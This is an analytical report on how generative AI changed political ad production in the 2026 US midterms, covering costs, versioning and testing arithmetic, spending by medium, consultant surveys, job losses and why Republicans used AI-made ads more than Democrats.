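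During the government shutdown of October 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us". No video of the remark existed, so the NRSC generated one, with a small "AI generated" tag in the corner, according to KBIA's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025). The shutdown began on October 1 and KBIA was discussing the ad by October 20, so the interview, script, generation and release together took less than three weeks. They may have taken much less time.

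In January 2026, Paxton's campaign similarly illustrated a metaphor by sharing a video of Senator John Cornyn, Paxton's opponent in the Republican primary, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett (Texas Tribune, 2026). Paxton's post said that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". A graphic artist could have pasted their heads onto a pair of dancers, but the result would have looked much cruder.

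Release dates can make AI look faster than it is. The NRSC released its ad of Talarico reading his posts within weeks of his winning the Democratic nomination on March 3. But the posts were old, so the committee could have prepared the ad in February if it expected him to win. An ad about a remark made the day before would be a much better test of speed, and the Schumer video is the closest example here.

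On Beverly Boy's 48-hour schedule, a response ad built from existing footage would take about 36 hours without AI, because it needs no shoot. If AI halved the 18 hours of editing, the ad would be ready in about 27. That could get it out a news cycle earlier, though the saving falls well short of "weeks to hours". Posting the ad only on social media would also save most of the delivery time, with or without AI. The case for AI in rapid response is strongest when the alternative is no video at all, as it was for the NRSC.

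### A range for time and cost

The table sets the figures for AI-made ads beside those for conventional ones.

| Production | Time | Production cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi commercial (Michigan Public; Wrapbook) | two days | $2,000 | one finished national commercial |
| NRSC statement (NOTUS) | saves "hours, if not days" | saves "thousands of dollars" | AI in the committee's work generally |
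| Filing against El-Sayed (EconoTimes) | – | $12,187.50 | unnamed ad or ads, possibly AI-made |
| Conventional rush job (Beverly Boy) | 48 hours | – | approved script to delivery |
| Simple 15-second online spot (Beverly Boy) | – | $2,000–$8,000 | half-day shoot, crew of one or two |
| Conventional agency process (Adwave) | four to eight weeks | – | includes choosing an agency |
| Political TV ad, mid-2000s (Brabender) | – | $20,000 | typical budget, before inflation |

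A reasonable estimate for a fully generated 30-second ad is one to three days of work after the client agrees on a script, and $2,000 to $12,000. This excludes approval, legal review and clearance, which could easily double the time. A short clip for social media might take a few hours. The time estimate is weak because it rests on one commercial that one skilled person made in June 2025. Video generators have improved since then, so a practiced team in the autumn of 2026 may well have been faster. The top of the cost range is weaker still because it depends on a payment that may have had nothing to do with AI.

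The saving on each ad is even less certain because it depends on what the campaign would have done otherwise. It could be $30,000 and several weeks compared with an unhurried agency shoot, or nothing compared with a narrator reading old posts over stock footage.

Most of the people who describe these savings also profit from them. David Martin told The Washington Times (2026) that AI has removed the old cost barriers around television advertising. He co-founded Adwave, which sells quick ads. Accetturo's account brought attention to his own services. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that political strategists call AI video time- and cost-effective. They may be right, but strategists who sell ads benefit if clients believe it.

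Unreported failures are probably a bigger problem than salesmanship. If a media firm spends three days trying to generate a believable town hall, gives up and films one, no reporter writes about it, and its hours and fees don't enter any average. Suppose that one attempt in three fails after two days of work and that the successes also take two days. Each finished ad then takes an average of three days of work, including the failed attempts, although reporters would correctly put it at two. The actual failure rate is unknown. To measure the saving, researchers would need to give the same approved scripts to two teams, one with AI and one without, and log every hour, including those spent on unfinished ads.

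Even this rough price range affects how many ads a campaign can make. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants, speaking to NOTUS, used $200,000 as an example of a production budget that a small campaign couldn't afford. That would pay for ten ads at $20,000 each, sixteen at the price in the El-Sayed filing, or a hundred at Kalshi's price, though the campaign's lawyer would still need time to watch a hundred different ads.

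## Ad archives and spending data: versions for television, streaming and phones

Campaigns needed several versions of each ad long before generative AI, because no single file suits a television, a streaming app and a phone. A campaign's hundred files can therefore be versions of a smaller number of ads.

### What each outlet needs

Broadcast stations mostly sell 30-second slots and some 15-second ones. The ads are widescreen and play with the sound on, and everyone watching a station in the same media market, which often covers many counties, sees the same ad. CTV ads are also widescreen and run for similar lengths, but the buyer can choose which households get them, so neighbors watching the same program may see different ads.

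Online platforms vary more. YouTube sells six-second ads that viewers can't skip and longer ones they can skip after five seconds. Its short videos fill an upright phone screen. Meta's Facebook and Instagram show square and vertical videos, and many people scroll past them with the sound off, so the words have to appear on the screen. Meta lets a campaign upload a list of voters to reach. Since 2020, Google, which owns YouTube, has let election advertisers choose people only by age, gender, location and the subject of the page or video they are looking at.

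The shares in the table come from the Wesleyan Media Project and cover ads in races for House, Senate and governor from January 2025 through August 9, 2026.

| Medium | Share of spending | Usual lengths | Picture | Sound | Who gets the same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local broadcast | 45.5% | 30 seconds, some 15 | wide | on | a whole media market |
| CTV | 26.2% | 15 or 30 seconds | wide | on | chosen households |
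| Digital platforms | 14.2% | 6 seconds and up | wide, square or vertical | often off | groups of users |
| Local cable | 11.6% | 30 seconds | wide | on | a cable zone, often a few towns |
| Other (radio, satellite, national TV) | 2.5% | varies | varies | on | varies |

A YouTube ad can count as either CTV or digital, depending on the screen. The project counts ads in smart-TV apps, including YouTube's, as CTV, but it counts spending with Google as digital.

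Broadcast gets almost half of ad spending, but tailored versions are of little use there because a station can't send one ad to farmers and another to renters. Digital platforms, which can run almost any number of versions, get about a seventh. The number of versions could therefore grow greatly without much change in how the money is divided.

### Spending by medium

Broadcast and cable took about 61 percent of political ad spending in the 2026 cycle through October 28, compared with nearly 72 percent in the whole 2022 cycle, according to AdImpact data in *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* (Katz, 2026). Streaming more than doubled its take and overtook cable.

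Spending on traditional television rose slightly in dollars. AdImpact puts total ad spending for 2022 at $8.9 billion, and the 2026 total had passed $11 billion by late October. Broadcast and cable together therefore took in roughly $6.7 billion, up from $6.4 billion in 2022, while everything else rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.3 billion. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the final total for the cycle at more than $12 billion.

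Most of the growth in streaming ad spending seems to have come before campaigns made much use of AI. Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* reports AdImpact's forecast that CTV would take 23 percent of spending in 2026, only two points more than in 2024. That implies about $2.35 billion in 2024, and AdImpact later forecast $2.7 billion for 2026. If the 2026 figure is at least double the one for 2022, streaming took no more than about $1.35 billion in 2022. Roughly three-quarters of the growth had therefore happened by 2024, when the Wesleyan project found almost no AI-made ads. Campaigns already wanted versions of their ads for more screens before AI gave them a cheaper way to make them.

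The split also shifted toward broadcast during the cycle. In the spring, broadcast had 42 percent and CTV almost 30 percent, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*. The project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) put the shares at 43.3 and 27.4 percent by mid-June. Broadcast gained another two points by August, when broadcast and cable together had 57 percent. Katz's 61 percent is consistent with a further move toward television in the fall, although AdImpact's data also cover more kinds of races.

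Through August 9, Senate candidates put 26 percent of their ad money into digital platforms, while outside groups in the same races put in 11 percent. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, had spent over $14 million on ads by mid-June, most of it on digital ads. Fundraising probably explains much of the difference between candidates and outside groups, because candidates use online ads to find small donors. A click that leads to a donation pays for itself, so these campaigns have the most reason to make many versions and see which ones work.

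MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, did favor streaming and digital advertising. It sponsored $18 million of ads in the Texas Senate race in about three weeks of September, largely on connected TV (CTV) and digital platforms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026). Outside groups are at less of a disadvantage on streaming services because the discounted candidate rate applies to stations but not to those services.

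### From one master to 144 files

Suppose a House campaign has finished a 30-second widescreen ad in English, which editors call the master. The campaign wants to try three openings, show local scenes to voters in four parts of the district, add a Spanish version, fit three frame shapes and make a shorter cut.

A campaign adapting a 30-second ad for YouTube starts with the opening because viewers can skip the ad after five seconds. A language model can generate twenty first lines in a minute, and the staff choose three. With the narrator's permission, a speech generator reads the new lines in the narrator's voice, so the other 25 seconds can stay as they are.

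The next step is to add local images. An image generator can supply a main street or a school for each part of the district, but a generated main street may look nothing like the real one, and residents would notice. A volunteer with a phone could photograph four real streets in an afternoon, so AI helps less with this step than with the others, unless the scene is too generic for anyone to recognize.

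For the Spanish version, a language model translates the script and a cloned voice reads it. Spanish usually takes longer to say than English, so somebody has to trim the translation to fit 30 seconds, and a fluent speaker has to check it. If the candidate talks to the camera, their lips won't match the Spanish audio. Software can redraw the mouth, but that makes the ad a deepfake of the campaign's own candidate.

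Changing the frame shape is hard because cropping removes much of the picture. A standard wide picture is 1,920 pixels across and 1,080 high. A vertical crop that keeps the full height is about 608 pixels across, so it loses 68 percent of the picture. A square crop loses 44 percent. Editing software can follow the speaker's face to keep it in the crop. An editor can instead keep the whole wide picture and use AI to generate more image above and below it, but in a vertical frame the generated part would fill 68 percent of the screen. Either way, an editor has to move the headlines and the "paid for by" notice.

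A shorter cut of an ad needs a new script. If 30 seconds holds about 75 words, 15 seconds holds about 37 and six seconds about 15, enough for a name and one accusation. On television, federal candidates must also say that they approve the ad, which takes about three seconds, or a fifth of a 15-second spot.

Three openings for each of four areas make 12 ads. Two languages bring the number to 24, three shapes to 72 and two lengths to 144:

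3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144

Adding the six-second cut would raise the total from 144 files to 216. Only 48 of the 144 have the wide picture that television needs, and a broadcast station would probably use just a few of those. The other 96 are for phones and social media feeds.

Watching all 144 files takes 54 minutes, and a lawyer has to read only 12 scripts because the local images don't change the words. Someone still has to watch every file, because the chance of at least one mistake rises with the number of files. If each file has a 1 percent chance of an error, such as a cut-off disclaimer or the wrong town, and the errors are independent, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of the 144 contains an error.

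Ordinary editing software has long been able to crop and shorten a video without AI. AI saves more on steps that used to require another person, such as a second narrator or a translator.

### How many impressions a test needs

With 144 versions, a campaign will want to know which ones work best. Online advertisers usually compare click rates. An impression is one showing of an ad, and the click rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Small differences can easily be luck, so each version needs enough impressions to rule luck out. A common rule of thumb is:

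n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of impressions each version needs, p is the average of the two click rates being compared, and d is their difference. The term p(1 − p) measures how much individual results vary. The factor of 16 gives the test about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

Suppose one version has a click rate of 1.0 percent and another 1.2 percent. The average rate, p, is 0.011 and the difference, d, is 0.002, so n is about 43,500 impressions per version. The weaker version would get about 435 clicks and the better one about 522. Giving all 144 versions that many impressions would take about 6.3 million in total.

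At an illustrative price of $10 per 1,000 impressions, the test would cost $63,000. A Senate campaign could afford that, but a down-ballot campaign with a total budget of $5,000 could test only 11 versions and would have no money left to run the winning version. AI can make the other 133 versions for almost nothing, but testing them would still require just as many viewers.

Big differences between ads take far fewer impressions to detect. Telling a click rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent takes only about 2,400 impressions per version, so a small campaign would do better to test two or three very different ads than many slight variations of one.

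Testing many versions at once also produces false winners. If all 144 versions were equally good and the campaign compared the master with the other 143, about seven would look better or worse by chance. A standard strict enough for 143 comparisons would require about 106,000 impressions per version, or 15 million in total.

The campaign can spend less by testing the elements of the ad instead of every file. Each of the three openings appears in 48 files, so the campaign can pool their results and compare the openings with about 131,000 impressions in total. It can use the same impressions to compare the languages or the lengths. But pooling finds the opening that does best on average, and campaigns tailor ads because different audiences may prefer different openings. Finding the best opening for each of the four areas would take about 522,000 impressions, which is a twelfth of the full test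 but still more than the small campaign could buy.

All of this assumes that each user is shown a version at random. In normal use, a platform's software soon shows more of whichever version is getting clicks, and may show different versions to different kinds of people. A higher click rate may then come from a more responsive audience rather than a better ad. The platforms offer split tests that divide users at random, but the campaign has to choose to run one.

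A test of clicks, however well designed, doesn't measure votes. The people who click on a political ad are often committed supporters, whose votes the campaign already has, or opponents who want to argue. Others click by accident. An undecided voter may watch the whole ad and be persuaded without clicking. Rahmanan suggests that for the strangest AI ads, getting people to watch and share them may have become as important as persuading anyone. A campaign that keeps whichever version gets the most clicks will move toward such ads whether or not they win votes. Whether tailored versions persuade better is a separate question that needs experiments.

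Most ad spending also goes to media where click testing doesn't work. Broadcast and cable viewers have nothing to click on, and CTV viewers can at most scan a code with their phones. The digital platforms where clicks are routine received 14 percent of spending.

### How many versions campaigns ran

Nobody seems to have measured the reported rise in the number of ad versions in 2026. Josh Bramlett told Rahmanan that a campaign can now make dozens of digital variations, but he did not count how many any campaign had made. No campaign, agency or platform appears to have published the number of versions it ran in September or October. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) described AI-made ads in late October as cheaper. Lower prices would make more versions affordable, but they are only indirect evidence that campaigns made more.

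The tracked total of 220 AI-made ads also doesn't show how many versions were made. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains how the project finds such ads but does not specify whether a 30-second spot and its 15-second cut count as one ad or two. If they count as one, the 220 ads could represent thousands of files.

Campaigns could make large numbers of ad versions before generative AI, so a high count is not enough to show that AI was used. In 2016 Trump's campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its Facebook ads, according to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg reported on in 2018. Hillary Clinton's campaign ran 66,000. Software can produce such numbers without generative AI by combining headlines, pictures and buttons in every possible way. Making enough versions of simple online ads therefore stopped being a problem a decade ago.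 Generative AI makes it possible to do the same with video and speech, where each version used to need an editor or a narrator.

### What the archives can show

The best places to look for a count of ad versions are Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center, public collections of the political ads each company has sold. Each entry shows the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, and ranges for its spending and impressions. Both companies also publish spending totals, Meta by day for each combination of page and "paid for by" notice, and Google by week. No published count of versions from either archive has turned up for the fall of 2026.

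The number of entries in an ad archive can be higher or lower than the number of versions a campaign made. A campaign that aims one video at three audiences may create three entries for the same file, while an advertiser can give Meta several pictures and headlines under a single entry and let its software combine them. To count versions, a researcher would have to compare the files themselves, grouping those with the same soundtrack or nearly the same script.

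The spending ranges are also too wide to show how much a campaign spent on small ads. Meta's lowest range is under $100. If all 144 files in the example fell into that range, the campaign might have spent a few hundred dollars on them or more than $14,000. The range can still help a researcher estimate the most impressions an ad could have had. At $10 per 1,000 impressions, an ad that cost less than $100 had fewer than 10,000, under a quarter of what the click test above requires. A researcher who found hundreds of such entries from one campaign could conclude that the campaign had made many versions but could not have learned much from small differences between them.

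Neither archive can reliably show whether AI made a version. Unlabeled AI use is as hard to spot in the archives as in the television ads that the Wesleyan coders watch, and the archives hold far more ads.

Most CTV ads are missing from public archives. Google's archive includes ads bought through Google, among them YouTube ads that people watch on a television, but no comparable public archive covers streaming services as a whole. Broadcast stations have to keep public files on the political airtime they sell, but streaming services don't, and the files list buyers, dates and prices without including the ads. AdImpact tracks CTV commercially, but it could easily miss a version that a campaign sends to a few hundred households. Outsiders can therefore hardly count any tailored versions on CTV, which receives about a quarter of spending.

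To measure the change fairly, researchers would take similar campaigns from 2022 and 2026, group their archived ads by master, and count the versions of each. They would have to adjust for spending, since total ad spending grew by about 35 percent between the two midterms and richer campaigns run more ads. If the typical Senate campaign went from 10 versions of each master to 40, for example, that would be a real rise, but AI might not explain all of it, because the platforms' own tools for combining pictures and text also improved over those four years. To find out how much of the rise came from AI, researchers would need the campaigns' production records or accounts from the people who made the ads.

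## Surveys and testimony: what changed for political consultants

Consultants rarely publish their production records, but several hundred of them have answered surveys about AI, and a few have described their work at length.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed its US members online from March 7 to 15, 2026. Of the 213 who answered, 45 percent were Democrats and 45 percent were Republicans. According to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 83 percent used AI at work at least a few times a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. The share using it several times a day rose from 23 to 48 percent.

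The increase is much too large to be chance, since each survey has a margin of error of about seven points. But the two groups were not quite alike, because the earlier survey, AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), included 61 lapsed members among its 200 respondents. If lapsed members were half as likely as current ones to use AI weekly, the 2025 figure for current members would have been about 70 percent, and the rise 13 points instead of 24. Members also chose whether to respond, and those who like AI may have been more likely to do so. That probably made the figures too high in both years, so the increase is more reliable than the 83 percent figure.

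Sixty-four percent of Republican respondents used AI daily, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. With about 96 respondents from each party, that 15-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, but it is probably real because AAPC found a 16-point gap in 2025.

AAPC also asked members to name the most valuable ways AI had helped their work.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents | 32% | 38% |
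| Summarizing research, news or transcripts | 24% | 37% |
| Brainstorming for message or strategy | 27% | 34% |
| Automating routine work such as meeting notes | 23% | 28% |
| Writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals | 26% | 20% |
| Writing ad scripts, talking points or speeches | 22% | 19% |
| Generating creative content such as videos and graphics | 12% | 16% |
| Coding and building tools | 15% | 13% |

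Most of the growth was in office work. Use of AI for the two tasks closest to making ads, which are writing scripts and producing creative content, barely changed. In 2025 only 9 percent named lower production costs, for instance from avoiding a shoot, as a benefit, although 19 percent considered lower costs one of AI's greatest opportunities.

AAPC finished its survey in mid-March, before most of the AI-made ads on the Wesleyan list had appeared. Greenwood cited the survey's 83 percent figure in October, alongside the $137 million spent on such ads. By then the survey was seven months old, and it was mostly about summaries and proposals.

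In a survey of 68 campaign professionals that Katie Harbath helped run in May, 53 percent said they used AI to generate material for ads. This is consistent with AAPC's 16 percent, because a consultant can use AI for ads and still find it more valuable for something else. The surveys' figures on tools are harder to reconcile. Harbath's newsletter, Anchor Change, reports that 43 percent of the Democrats in the May survey used ChatGPT, while AAPC's figure was 77 percent. That difference is too large to be chance, even with so few respondents, so the surveys probably reached different kinds of people.

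AAPC's respondents were also mostly senior. Fifty-seven percent owned their firm or were partners in it, and 2 percent held entry-level jobs. Only about 55 of the 213 did media consulting. The published results don't include hours worked, clients served or ads made, the figures needed to tell whether AI made firms more productive.

### Faster work or longer nights

Most consultants who praise AI say that it does routine work for them. David Kanevsky, whose firm 3D Strategic Research helped run both AAPC surveys, told NOTUS that AI would make consultants more efficient in the background but would not show up in ads in ways that voters see. Voters have since seen it in ads, but many other consultants agree with him about efficiency. One told AAPC's interviewers in 2025 that a good idea usually came after ten to thirty bad ones, and that ChatGPT could produce thirty bad ones in five minutes.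 In the May survey, 77 percent said they used AI to increase production, though that could mean memos rather than ads.

A firm that saves time this way could take on more clients. Suppose its staff have 2,000 hours in the fall and each client needs 100, so the firm can serve 20 clients. If AI cuts the work to 70 hours per client, the firm can serve 28. If checking what the AI wrote then adds ten hours per client, the number falls to 25. Firms have reason to check, since 66 percent of AAPC's respondents said they had run into problems with accuracy or reliability. No firm seems to have published its number of clients per employee before and after adopting AI, so the gain is plausible but unmeasured.

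Trent Wisecup of FP1 Strategies reports working longer hours with AI. In his essay of November 10, 2026, he describes still working at 4:12 a.m., with no deadline and no client waiting. He could already write an acceptable script in five minutes, so AI could save him very little time. He spends the extra hours on revision and believes the ads are better for it.

Gemini grades his scripts against 125 of his award-winning ads, so it has no examples of his failures for comparison. Awards are also a poor measure of whether an ad won votes, because people in the trade often judge them. An A from Gemini may therefore mean only that a script resembles ads other consultants admired.

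Revising until Gemini gives an A also makes the grade less informative. If a mediocre script had a 20 percent chance of getting an A by luck each time he resubmitted it, it would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one A within ten attempts.

Wisecup tells both Gemini and Claude to grade honestly, but agreement between them is not evidence that voters would agree. A second model can catch mistakes that only Gemini makes, but not the ones they share, such as overrating polished phrasing. Suppose each model gives an A to 40 percent of the scripts that would fail with voters. If their errors were unrelated, 16 percent of those scripts would get an A from both models, compared with 40 percent if their errors were identical.

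One of his panels of simulated voters has just two members, the typical man and the typical woman his candidate needs to win. Two invented people can't represent the range of opinion among the voters they stand for. He could test the panel on old ads that real voters had already rated, but he doesn't mention doing so.

Other Republicans use simulated voters on a larger scale. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a company whose AI agents imitate the voters of a particular area and answer polls in their place. Republicans who have used it say it models those voters well, costs less than polling and can predict reactions to an ad. These too are users' impressions, with no published comparison against real voters.

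Wisecup's method could improve his ads even if the grades are worthless. He says he bristles at criticism from colleagues but takes it better from software. A writer who goes through ten drafts instead of one has more chances to notice a weak line.

The essay also advertises FP1. It appeared a week after the election in a magazine that potential clients read. Wisecup assures them that anyone who copies the process will lack his creativity and experience. He says he sees results every day but doesn't report a win rate, a test or an example of a script that AI improved. A year earlier, in Campaigns & Elections' *'A Parody Tool'*, he had said he was still drawn to ads in which real people tell their own stories. His current process still allows for such ads because most of it takes place before filming.

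### How consultants earn their money

Whether a firm turns saved time into profit, lower prices or better ads depends partly on how it charges. A firm may take a production fee, a commission on ad placement, a retainer (a fixed monthly payment for advice) or a bonus if the client wins. *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017) cites an earlier survey in which 54 percent of consultants often took a percentage of the client's spending, 44 percent often charged a flat fee and 35 percent often had a victory bonus.

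The usual commission is 15 percent, according to the conservative activist Mark Meckler in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026). At that rate, a firm that places $1 million of airtime earns $150,000. Suppose it also charges $20,000 to produce the ad and pays $14,000 of that to a crew, an editor and a narrator, which leaves $6,000. If AI cuts those costs to $2,000, there are several possibilities:

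| | Production fee | Production costs | Left from production | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ad | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 | $150,000 |
| AI-made ad, same fee | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $150,000 |
| AI-made ad, competition lowers the fee | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| Same, but client places only $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |

In every case, production is a minor source of income for the firm with the million-dollar client. Cheaper production could slightly raise its commission if the client spends the savings on airtime. Firms that depend on production fees from small clients could lose income. The crew, editor and narrator have the most to lose, and most of their $14,000 has disappeared. A retainer stays the same until the client renegotiates it, but a client who knows that software now does the drafting has a good reason to do so.

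A media consultant's commission on airtime can exceed what the campaign pays for ad production. The Center for Public Integrity's *Campaign Consultants* gives an example from the 2000s, when Barack Obama's campaign reported paying David Axelrod's firm $6.2 million, including $5.7 million for airtime, $409,000 for production and $80,500 for itemized fees. The firm also received an undisclosed commission on the airtime. At the full 15 percent, this would have been $855,000, more than twice the production bill, though a client that size could probably negotiate a lower rate.

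To estimate how much media firms keep, Martin and Peskowitz compared congressional campaigns' payments to 297 firms with Nielsen's estimates of the airtime those campaigns received from 2010 to 2014. Campaigns paid between $1.41 and $1.44 for each dollar of airtime, and the difference covered production, staff, overhead and profit. Walsh (2019) gives a similar proportion for 2018, when consultants took $780 million of the $2.6 billion that congressional candidates spent on media. Martin and Peskowitz's estimate may be too high because Nielsen's data left out cable. If cable had added a fifth to every campaign's airtime, the figure would fall to about $1.20.

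PACs paid much more, between $2.51 and $2.69 per dollar of airtime. Martin and Peskowitz attribute this to weak supervision. They also found higher markups among first-time candidates. If that pattern still holds, PACs and first-time candidates are the least likely to see savings from AI on their bills, because they are the least likely to know what an ad costs to make.

Meckler expects AI to weaken consultants by taking away their placement fees. Consultants would lose those fees only if campaigns also learned to place their own ads, which is easier online than on television. A campaign that generates its own ad cheaply still has to buy airtime, and from 2010 to 2014 congressional campaigns bought less than 1 percent of their airtime directly.

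Digital firms are in a different position because their work takes more labor. Years before generative AI, Wesley Donehue of Push Digital complained in Campaigns & Elections' *It's an All-Out Commission War* that digital was the most time-consuming part of politics, while television consultants claimed the commission wherever the ad ran. AI could help digital firms more than anyone by reducing that labor, but clients could also decide that they don't need the firms.

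### Work lost and work added

The clearest evidence of lost work comes from voice acting. Before an ad maker hires a narrator, the client usually watches a rough cut with a temporary voiceover. Ad makers used to pay an actor for that recording and sometimes hired the same actor for the finished ad. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Stokes Concerns Among Political Voiceover Talent*, ad makers in 2025 were using AI mainly for these temporary recordings and still preferred people for the final version.

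Scott Lindman, a veteran agent, said that consultants he had worked with for 20 years were sending him little work. He acknowledged that 2025 was an off-year, but thought that demos and focus groups should have kept his actors busier. Ian Fishman, a voice actor in Minneapolis, was not worried about his own job, but he agreed that less experienced actors were losing the rough cuts.

The voice talent agency Impressive Talent has closed. Lisa Ristau, who founded it in 2017, decided to shut it in December 2025. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame*, she called AI "a big factor" but also cited falling pay rates, late payments and productions moving abroad. This is a single case, and the agency might have failed without AI. There seems to be no count of how much political voice work disappeared in 2026, when the midterms should have brought a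 recovery.

There are worries about jobs for editors and production crews, but no documented layoffs. Rebecca Pearcey of the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, who uses AI for early voiceovers, said at a 2025 conference that she didn't want to put her "production guys" out of a job. AI has also added some work, such as sorting generated clips and checking versions, and experienced editors are an obvious choice to do it. It is unknown whether this work makes up for the lost shoots.

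Junior staff may lose training as well as jobs. A Democratic consultant quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* worried that the "boring stuff" firms now give to AI is how beginners used to learn the trade. The consultant conceded that newcomers might simply need different skills, as they did when campaigns moved online.

Senior people seem less concerned. AAPC's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) concluded that AI was "not a job threat but a force multiplier", and in 2026 only 15 percent of AAPC's respondents put job losses among their top three concerns. But most of those respondents own the firms, and the survey did not include any assistants they had replaced with AI. An owner may well see AI as a force multiplier if a subscription can replace two assistants.

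Unlike the other executives, Phil Vangelakos of the Republican digital firm PDG predicted that AI would "collapse entire firms". He said in Campaigns & Elections' *The Republican Digital Firm Making a Big Bet on AI* that one communications person who is good at prompting could replace a digital department. PDG responded by building its own AI tools, including one that creates web pages to go with new ads. The only business in these accounts that has closed so far is Ristau's agency, which supplied consultants but was not a consulting firm itself.

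New companies have also entered the business. Campaigns & Elections' *The Startup Betting on an AI Advertising Tool For Politics* profiles BattlegroundAI, which sells campaigns and nonprofits a tool for making ads in a few clicks. The tool can take work from consultants if their clients use it directly, or save consultants work if they subscribe themselves. Topher Williams, a Democratic consultant, told NOTUS that smart campaigns won't want to hire a firm that relies too heavily on AI, though established consultants have a business reason to say so.

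Large firms have the advantage so far. In AAPC's 2026 survey, 61 percent of respondents at firms with more than 25 employees said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14 percent at firms with five or fewer. Seventy-two percent at the large firms expected to use AI significantly more than in 2024, compared with 44 percent at the smallest. A consultant working alone can subscribe to the same chatbot, but large firms can spread the cost of custom software over many clients.

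### Why Republicans put it in their ads

Republicans paid for 81 percent of the AI-made ads in the October count and Democrats for 12 percent. Consultants' daily use of AI differed much less, at 64 percent for Republicans and 49 percent for Democrats. Democrats were using AI but mostly keeping it out of their ads, or at least out of the parts where viewers could recognize it.

Republican and Democratic consultants differ too little on ethics to explain much of the seven-to-one gap between the parties. AAPC asked members about an AI recording of a candidate reading a real quotation from a printed article, which is close to what the NRSC did with Schumer. If the ad disclosed the use of AI, 48 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats considered it ethical. Without disclosure, 68 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats considered it unethical.

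Republican and Democratic consultants differ much more about whether AI is good for politics. Fifty-six percent of Republican consultants said its role in campaigns over the past year had been mostly positive, compared with 21 percent of Democrats. Axios reports that the White House set the tone for Republicans with its own AI-generated posts. When Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, faced criticism for a deepfake of Jon Ossoff, he replied, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." The NRSC defended its Schumer video by saying that AI was "here and not going anywhere", according to the Boston public radio station WBUR.

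The Democratic National Committee, by contrast, has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. It allows Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, and an official told Axios that Gemini fits better with the committee's existing tools. The ban probably had little effect on ads because it covers only the committee's employees, and 77 percent of the Democratic consultants in AAPC's survey used ChatGPT and 45 percent used Claude. Axios also found Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their jobs, but those worries apply to office work at least as much as to ads.

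Fear of a backlash fits the pattern better, because voters can only punish AI use they notice. In Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), Democratic strategists said AI attacks could alienate voters who already worry about misleading messages, and polls do show wide disapproval. James Talarico made that worry a campaign theme. In one ad he walked through a warehouse of televisions playing AI-made attacks on him, and another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." After those ads, even one AI-made attack from his own side would have been embarrassing.

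Some Democratic ad makers objected on professional grounds too. In Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*, Nicolas Magalhaes of SBDigital said ad makers had always clipped and remixed their opponents' words, but the opponents had at least spoken those words. Megan Sullivan of GtP Media thought the small "AI generated" tag on the Schumer video was not enough.

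Republicans had less to lose from criticism and sometimes welcomed it. One Republican ad maker told Campaigns & Elections that reporters love to cover AI ads and that "most press is good press". Collins's video got national coverage, although some of the criticism came from fellow Republicans. The supply of labor may also have mattered. Martin and Peskowitz found that Republicans paid about 30 cents more per dollar of airtime than Democrats, which they link to a shortage of conservatives in the consulting business. If Republican firms still have trouble finding creative staff, they benefit more than Democratic firms from software that replaces some of those workers. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

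Clients in either party could have overruled their consultants, but few seem to have pushed for AI. Fifty-six percent of AAPC's respondents said clients had asked about it. Only 8 percent said most clients actively wanted it, while 23 percent said most were open to it but had questions and 10 percent described skepticism or resistance. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here’s How* treats the 8 percent as a share of the consultants whose clients had asked. But the four possible answers add up to 54 percent, so the percentages are almost certainly shares of everyone surveyed, and the correct figure for consultants whose clients had asked is about one in seven. A third of the respondents to the May survey had no AI policy of any kind, which probably left the decision to whoever was making the ad.

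## Case reports and spending records: what changed for small campaigns

Many candidates for local office can't hire the consultants in these surveys, because their whole budget is smaller than the price of one conventional ad. AI could let these candidates make a video ad when they otherwise wouldn't have one.

### What small campaigns can afford

Campaign budgets vary widely, even within one county. Candidates for the Deschutes County Commission in Oregon raised more than $1 million in total, according to OPB's *Deschutes County Commission races bring in over $1M in fundraising* (2026). Bend Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website* lists 15 candidates, so the average was about $67,000. By mid-May, Ron Boozell had raised nothing, and Jennifer Letz, the mayor of Sisters, had chosen not to raise money.

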